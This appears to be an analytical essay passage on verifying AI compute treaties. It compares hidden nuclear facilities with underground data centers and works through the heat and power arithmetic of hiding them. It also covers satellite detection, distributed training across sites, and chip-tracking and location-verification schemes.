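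When Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, the agency lost track of new rotors and bellows as well as complete centrifuges. A workshop that made parts for only five centrifuges a day could have made enough for more than 5,000 by the time Israel began bombing in June 2025, compared with the roughly 3,000 that Fordow had room for.

Israel attacked at least three centrifuge manufacturing sites during the June war. One was a workshop in Isfahan where the IAEA had once had cameras. "We know this facility well," IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025). The attack on it does not show whether Israel could find any workshop that Iran set up after the cameras were gone.

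In November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security judged that Iran did not appear able to make centrifuges in significant numbers, because its manufacturing sites were severely damaged or destroyed. This is probably right about the known sites, but the coalition's assessments in Iraq showed how misleading a list of known sites can be. The same month, the IAEA's governing board asked for regular information on Iran's centrifuge inventories (IAEA 2026). Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). Without the old production records, the agency would struggle to confirm an Iranian declaration even if its inspectors returned.

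Iran spread some stages of production more widely than others. The Institute refers to a single facility for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and lists it among the damaged sites. Its loss would restrict Iran's supply of new material, but the uranium already enriched to 60% would not have to pass through that plant again. A modest number of hidden centrifuges could therefore still matter if Iran could recover the uranium and install the machines undetected.

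## Could an underground data center stay hidden?

Putting a large AI data center underground could hide the building and the machines from a verifier checking a treaty that limited AI compute. But the data center would still use as much electricity as a town, day and night, and have to get rid of nearly all of it as heat. A centrifuge workshop, by contrast, can pass for any other small factory.

### What a large site needs

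Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, named after the H100 chip that Nvidia released in 2022. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s, with their servers and network switches, need about 150 megawatts. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 100 megawatts would run about 67,000 H100s.

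Such a site needs a substation, either high-voltage lines or a power plant, backup generators, cooling machinery, fiber-optic cables and a steady supply of parts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maps AI data centers, gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt in its *Methodology*, or $3 billion for 100 megawatts. Technicians have to stay close to the machines because faults are frequent. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

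Building a data center underground also requires excavation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, write that a 10-megawatt data center fits in roughly 2,000 square meters. At the same density, a 100-megawatt data center would take up 20,000 square meters. If its halls were 6 meters high, builders would have to remove 120,000 cubic meters of solid rock, or about 18,000 truckloads once broken up. Using an old mine would require much less digging.

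Other underground sites use far less power. Fordow could hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Even if each had used 1.5 kilowatts, as much as an H100 and its supporting equipment, the plant would have drawn only 4.5 megawatts, and real centrifuges use a fraction of that. A missile store needs power for little more than lighting and ventilation.

### Carrying away 100 megawatts of heat

Suppose that the owner cools a 100-megawatt site with outside air, which leaves 10°C warmer than it entered. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and warming a kilogram by 1°C takes about 1,005 joules:

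100,000,000 W / (1.2 × 1,005 × 10) ≈ 8,300 cubic meters of air per second

If the air moves at 10 meters a second, the exhaust needs 830 square meters of openings, equal to 23 tunnels that are each 6 meters wide and 6 meters high. The incoming air needs another 23 tunnels of the same size.

Evaporating water removes much more heat per kilogram, about 2.4 million joules:

100,000,000 W / 2,400,000 J/kg ≈ 42 kg per second, or about 3,600 tonnes a day

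This would empty an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 hours. The water has to reach the site through a pipe or from a well, and it leaves as warm, wet air. The owner could instead run river or sea water through the site, but if that water warmed by 10°C, the site would need about 2,400 liters a second.

Storing one day's heat in the surrounding rock would warm about 400,000 cubic meters of it by 10°C. That is more than three times the volume of the halls, and storing the next day's heat would take the same amount of additional rock.

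Depth doesn't change any of these figures. The power supply is also hard to hide at this size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. Burying a line would take a long time, and satellites could see the work. A power plant at the site would add its own heat.

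A verifier with good satellites would therefore probably notice a 100-megawatt site, even under a mountain. Recognizing it as a data center is harder, because a smelter or chemical plant also uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. The draft treaty addresses this by extending inspections to other heavy power users, possibly including every aluminum smelter.

### Smaller sites and busy surroundings

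An underground data center's signs shrink in proportion to the power it uses. In the table, the number of chips depends on whether each needs 1.5 kilowatts, as Teague and colleagues estimate, or about 1 kilowatt, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. The last column draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's account of ordinary data centers above ground.

| Power | H100s | Air per second | Water evaporated per day | Typical outdoor cooling equipment |
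|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 67,000–100,000 | 8,300 cubic m | 3,600 tonnes | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers |
| 10 MW | 6,700–10,000 | 830 cubic m | 360 tonnes | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1 MW | 670–1,000 | 83 cubic m | 36 tonnes | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | 67–100 | 8 cubic m | 4 tonnes | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

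Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Their main evidence is a test by Joshua Clymer, whose program for finding data centers in satellite images recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to identify smaller sites than Clymer's program could.

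Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data center draws nearly the same power at all hours, which distinguishes it from an office or a shop but not from a cryptocurrency mine, telephone exchange or cold store. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data center would be one of millions of customers of that size.

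Existing industry makes a data center of any size harder to detect. A 10-megawatt site beside a factory that uses 300 megawatts would raise the area's consumption by only about 3%, which could pass for a change in the factory's output. The factory's heat, trucks and power lines would also give a satellite analyst less reason to look closely. Burying a 1-megawatt site would make little difference to the verifier, because the site would reveal very little even in an ordinary building. Teague and colleagues likewise think a state could more easily disguise a data center as an industrial building than put one underground or under the sea.

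Better chips will make the 10-megawatt limit less useful. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the computing equipment at one Google site in Nebraska uses 237 megawatts and provides 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects that the site's equipment will provide 904,000 on 395 megawatts by late 2028. At those ratios, 10 megawatts of computing equipment would provide about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and nearly 23,000 by late 2028.

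### What outside observers have achieved

Epoch AI uses news reports, company statements, building permits and earlier research to find a data center's likely location, then buys satellite images of it. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site uses, because it has to remove the heat that power produces. At one building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it initially put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling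 unit for another. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the most powerful AI data center of 2026. Epoch's September 2026 ranking put its power at about 946 megawatts, more than nine times that of the site in the heat calculation.

In November 2025 Epoch's map covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later Epoch put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–78%. Epoch looks mainly for large, recent sites, most of them in the United States, and has not tried to list every data center, so the missing share doesn't measure how much compute anyone has hidden.

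The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests the method on two sites, including a 100-megawatt data center built by Khazna at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, images showed only fenced construction yards and storage units, which could have belonged to almost any project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

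The other site is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that its capacity was about the same. The utility's later statements were broadly consistent with this. Photographs taken from an aircraft in March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI's permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

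In Memphis, observers caught a company exceeding what it had declared, as a treaty verifier would hope to do, but they already knew the site's address. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch's experience is slightly more encouraging. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched Madison County and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. In each case, though, they already had a reason to search the area.

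These owners, who were not trying to hide, announced projects, applied for permits and used public utilities. A state with a secret site would avoid leaving such records wherever it could. The mapping shows how much analysts can measure once they know where to look, but it is much weaker evidence of their chances of finding a site its owner wants to keep secret.

### Data centers that are openly underground

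Several companies already run data centers underground and advertise them. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof has one in a former nuclear shelter beneath Stockholm. Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies an old mine beside a fjord, which supplies its cooling water. In Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain keeps servers in a former limestone mine. Companies usually choose these sites for physical security, ready-made space and cheap cooling.

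A verifier therefore can't assume that the owner of an underground data center is hiding it, just as an analyst couldn't assume that every North Korean tunnel held weapons. A better test is whether the owner has declared the site and whether its power supply and cooling match the declaration.

### How confident are the verification studies?

The main studies of AI treaties give little weight to satellite images alone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden data centers as separate from checking declared ones. For that search they rely mainly on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. They class satellite images and open sources as "less robust" supplements. They think states could eventually become confident that others were complying,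 but rate the effectiveness of all three main methods as unclear.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They write that a state acting alone can learn the "broad shape" of another's investment in compute and power. That might expose a program of several gigawatts, but probably not a single 10-megawatt hall. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to "hoping to detect secret data centers".

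Koopmanschap and Barten give the most specific limits. They think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that a verifier could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. They say researchers have barely studied active concealment, so this range is very uncertain.

Production figures also give an estimated ceiling. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Together in one place, those chips would need roughly 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2. The heat calculation therefore sets a much tighter limit on a single hidden site than the chip records do.

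Inspectors could settle most doubts about a suspected site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would give them access within 24 hours and let officials search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Server racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside, so a visit should not leave the kind of uncertainty that followed the visit to Kumchang-ri. But each inspection would need consensus in the treaty's executive council, so a suspected state with a seat on the council could block it.

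The draft would also limit these inspections to 20 a year in each country. Suppose a country has 10,000 electricity customers, each with a steady load of about 1 megawatt, and a screening program wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would need five years to visit those 100 sites. But the draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which might use only 16 to 24 kilowatts. To find a cluster that small, a verifier would need an informant or a record of where the chips went.

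## Could AI training spread over many sites escape a count?

A state that could not hide one large data center might divide its chips among many small ones and train a single model on all of them. A verifier could respond by counting chips as they leave the factory, much as START monitors counted missiles. Whether dispersal would help the state depends on how well chips at distant sites can train one model together.

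### Why training keeps chips close together

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips analyze a batch of data, improve the parameters slightly, share the update with one another and repeat. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers an extreme case in which home internet connections sending 60 megabits a second link the chips training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each update would take about eight days, and the full run of about 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

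Companies therefore usually put the chips in one building or on one campus and connect them with very fast cables. Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop them all. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 150,000 chips, one would fail about every three and a half minutes. A single tightly connected group used 88% of its capacity for useful work, while 16 loosely connected groups used 99%. This gives companies a commercial reason to loosen the links between chips, so the methods for doing so will probably improve even if nobody uses them to hide training.

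### What less frequent exchange changes

Suppose that a model has 100 billion parameters and each takes up 2 bytes. One full exchange is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. The average data rate depends on how often the sites make this exchange:

Every 10 seconds: 1,600 / 10 = 160 gigabits a second

Every 5,000 seconds: 1,600 / 5,000 = 0.32 gigabits a second

The higher rate requires special equipment, but a good commercial internet connection can handle the lower one. Real systems are more complicated because they send data in both directions, often compressed or in parts. The calculation also does not estimate how much worse the resulting model might be. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a comparable reduction, from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84, in a Google simulation of eight data centers.

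Between exchanges, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the copies drift apart. Epoch AI reports that sites using a 2023 method called DiLoCo could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one was equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one site to produce an equally good model, though nobody has tested this at anything near that scale.

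### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training across one company's data centers from training by many separate participants over the internet. NVIDIA and Google have tested training across data centers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run over the internet.

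| Run | Parameters | Sites | Links between sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centers about 1,000 km apart, with about 1,500 chips each | Long-distance data center network | Over 96% of the speed at a single site |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Data centers in four US regions | 2–5 gigabits a second | Over 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization |
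| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, most with eight chips | Internet, at most 0.5 gigabits a second in and 0.11 out | Computing 94.5% of the time |

The efficiency figures measure different things. NVIDIA compared its training speed with that of a single data center, while the Covenant figure reflects only how little time the chips spent waiting. They computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. Neither figure measures model quality. Google did compare quality, and models trained with its method averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

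Microsoft is building much larger linked sites. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network connecting its Fairwater campuses, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents them as sites that can work together on one job. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at the Atlanta campus alone is equivalent to 769,000 H100s and uses 636 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how companies could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links add failures, engineering work and permits.

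Spreading a run over campuses of this size would do little to hide it. The smallest of the 23 sites would use about 300 megawatts, three times as much as the underground data center in the earlier heat calculation. A verifier could see all the campuses, but would have to add them together instead of judging each by itself.

The Covenant run was far less conspicuous because it was far smaller. Analysts commonly estimate the computing in a training run as six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

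6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, or roughly 1,000 times as much. The gap in equipment was even wider. Twenty sites with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips each would be equivalent to perhaps 400 H100s, about one two-thousandth of the Atlanta campus. Lidin and colleagues found that their model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023.

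But a treaty might set its limit far below the frontier. The draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, only about twice the size of the Covenant run. The participants in that run worked openly and coordinated on a public blockchain. But the run shows that training over the internet is already close to the strictest proposed limit, though far behind what companies do on their own campuses.

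### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers. Each would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is less than the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably identify a data center. They argue that a determined state could easily afford such a split even if it cost 30% more than a single site. Searching for data centers would also waste much of the verifier's effort, because more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI when they wrote in 2024. Some data centers also run classified networks that no government would readily open to inspectors.

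They therefore recommend tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the advanced chips that AI needs. A verifier would use declarations, inspections and monitoring at the plants to establish how many chips exist, and then make sure none disappear. The table compares this with START.

| | Mobile missiles under START | AI chips under a tracking system |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | One monitored plant for the SS-25 | Fewer than 20 plants, run by a few companies |
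| Identity | Serial number on the canister and, for newer missiles, the first stage | Entry in a registry, possibly backed by a secret key inside the chip |
| Declared locations | Bases, storage sites and other listed places | Registered data centers |
| Inspections | Visits to count missiles and read their numbers | Visits to count chips, with cameras to show removals |
| Transfers | Notices and time limits | A report of every sale or move |
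| End of life | Destruction by an agreed procedure | A report of retirement, ideally with proof of destruction |

The small number of producers is the best reason to think the START approach could work. Tracking is also particularly useful against distributed training. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a spread-out run is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to keep them all out of a registry.

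AI chips are harder to count than missiles because a chip fits in a bag. The monitors at Votkinsk could let through without inspection any vehicle too small to hold a missile. Monitors at a chip plant would have to rely on production records, and would need to know what happened to rejected chips as well as good ones.

AI chips are also far more numerous than missiles. A 1% error in a count of 200 missiles is two missiles, which would hardly change the military balance. The same error in a count of 20 million AI chips is 200,000 chips, twice as many as in Scher and Thiergart's example. A chip registry would therefore have to be far more accurate than a missile database to rule out a significant violation.

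Missiles had one legal owner in each country, whereas companies, universities and governments all buy AI chips, and many rent or resell them. A server in a warehouse would not arouse suspicion as an SS-25 would have. Millions of chips are already in use, which is a larger version of the problem START had with SS-25s built before the monitors arrived. Smugglers have also taken some chips past American export controls. Rahman notes that in 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report such violations.

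Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so a hidden stock would use more and more power than current equipment for the same work. But training methods improve faster, reducing the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. A job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. The number of missing chips that a verifier can safely ignore therefore keeps falling.

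### Asking a chip where it is

Some researchers propose that chips should prove their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a question, and the chip would reply with a signature made from its secret key. The delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away:

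10 ms / 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

Indirect cables and slow equipment delay a chip's replies, which can make it seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Timing its replies to several servers would narrow the area where it could be.

The method depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could trust the results. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary features, and manufacturers cannot always add them later.

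A chip that is switched off cannot respond to a location check. If 1% of 10 million chips stopped responding in a year, inspectors would have to account for 100,000 chips, some broken, some in storage and perhaps some hidden. Inspectors could therefore use location checks to identify which chips to ask about, but they would still need to visit sites.

An owner of mobile missiles would never let them report their positions, because an attacker might learn those positions too. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for chips, since a check could show which country a chip was in without revealing the building. START's large deployment areas were a similar compromise for launchers.

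### Would moving chips be like moving launchers?

A handful of trucks could carry servers holding 5,000 chips, so a state could move them before an inspection. But the chips would be harder to use after a move than a mobile missile launcher, which carries what it needs to fire. Iraqi crews could set up, launch and leave in well under an hour. The chips can't run until they reach a site with 6 megawatts of power, a cooling system and a data connection, and they have to stay there long enough to make progress on a training run that may last months.

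A cluster would also lose computing time with each move. If it worked for two weeks between moves and each move took four days, it would be idle 22% of the time. The state would also have to pay for spare sites, and their power lines and cooling equipment would remain visible while the sites stood empty. A searcher could map the suitable sites and check only those, as it could for launchers that shelter in known tunnels.

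Moving chips would be more like Iraq's effort in 1991 to deceive inspectors by shifting nuclear equipment than like the Scud crews' nightly movements. It might defeat a single inspection visit, but it would work less well against inspectors with cameras at the declared sites and the right to search departing vehicles.

### A serious gap, or a small one?

The strongest warnings come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that published both the draft superintelligence treaty and Scher and Thiergart's study. Rahman, who also works there, concludes that distributed training could get around every computing limit governments have set or researchers have proposed, but that chip registries, whistleblower programs and short-notice inspections could together let verifiers detect it again. That conclusion extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and Rahman acknowledges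 substantial uncertainty about the largest runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling.

Epoch AI is less worried, mainly because of the number of chips involved. It found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The gap would close in about five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch doubts they will. It thinks internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on the largest volunteer computing project and the equipment behind Bitcoin, but does not expect their runs to catch up with the frontier this decade. Kryś and colleagues also think it is unclear how far these methods can keep up.

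Epoch's argument is persuasive about volunteers and small companies, which have to gather chips from many owners. It is less reassuring about a state that already controls hundreds of thousands of chips, because it only has to keep enough of them out of the count. A treaty that held back frontier training would also make the frontier easier for a violator to catch up with. The scale required is therefore a good safeguard against secret runs as large as those at the biggest campuses, but a weak one if the treaty's limit is close to 10²⁴ operations.

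Baker and colleagues group large, scattered collections of chips with hidden data centers as one problem, and the checks they propose include records of who has held each chip. A training run spread over 20 sites also needs technicians and suppliers at each one, any of whom might inform a verifier. Rahman expects whistleblower programs to work well against companies but poorly against states, which can threaten or isolate their staff.

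Finding one site could prove a violation without stopping the training, because the methods that let training continue after a hardware failure would also let it continue after inspectors closed a site. Inspectors would therefore need to use the first site's records and staff to find the other sites, and visit them at about the same time.
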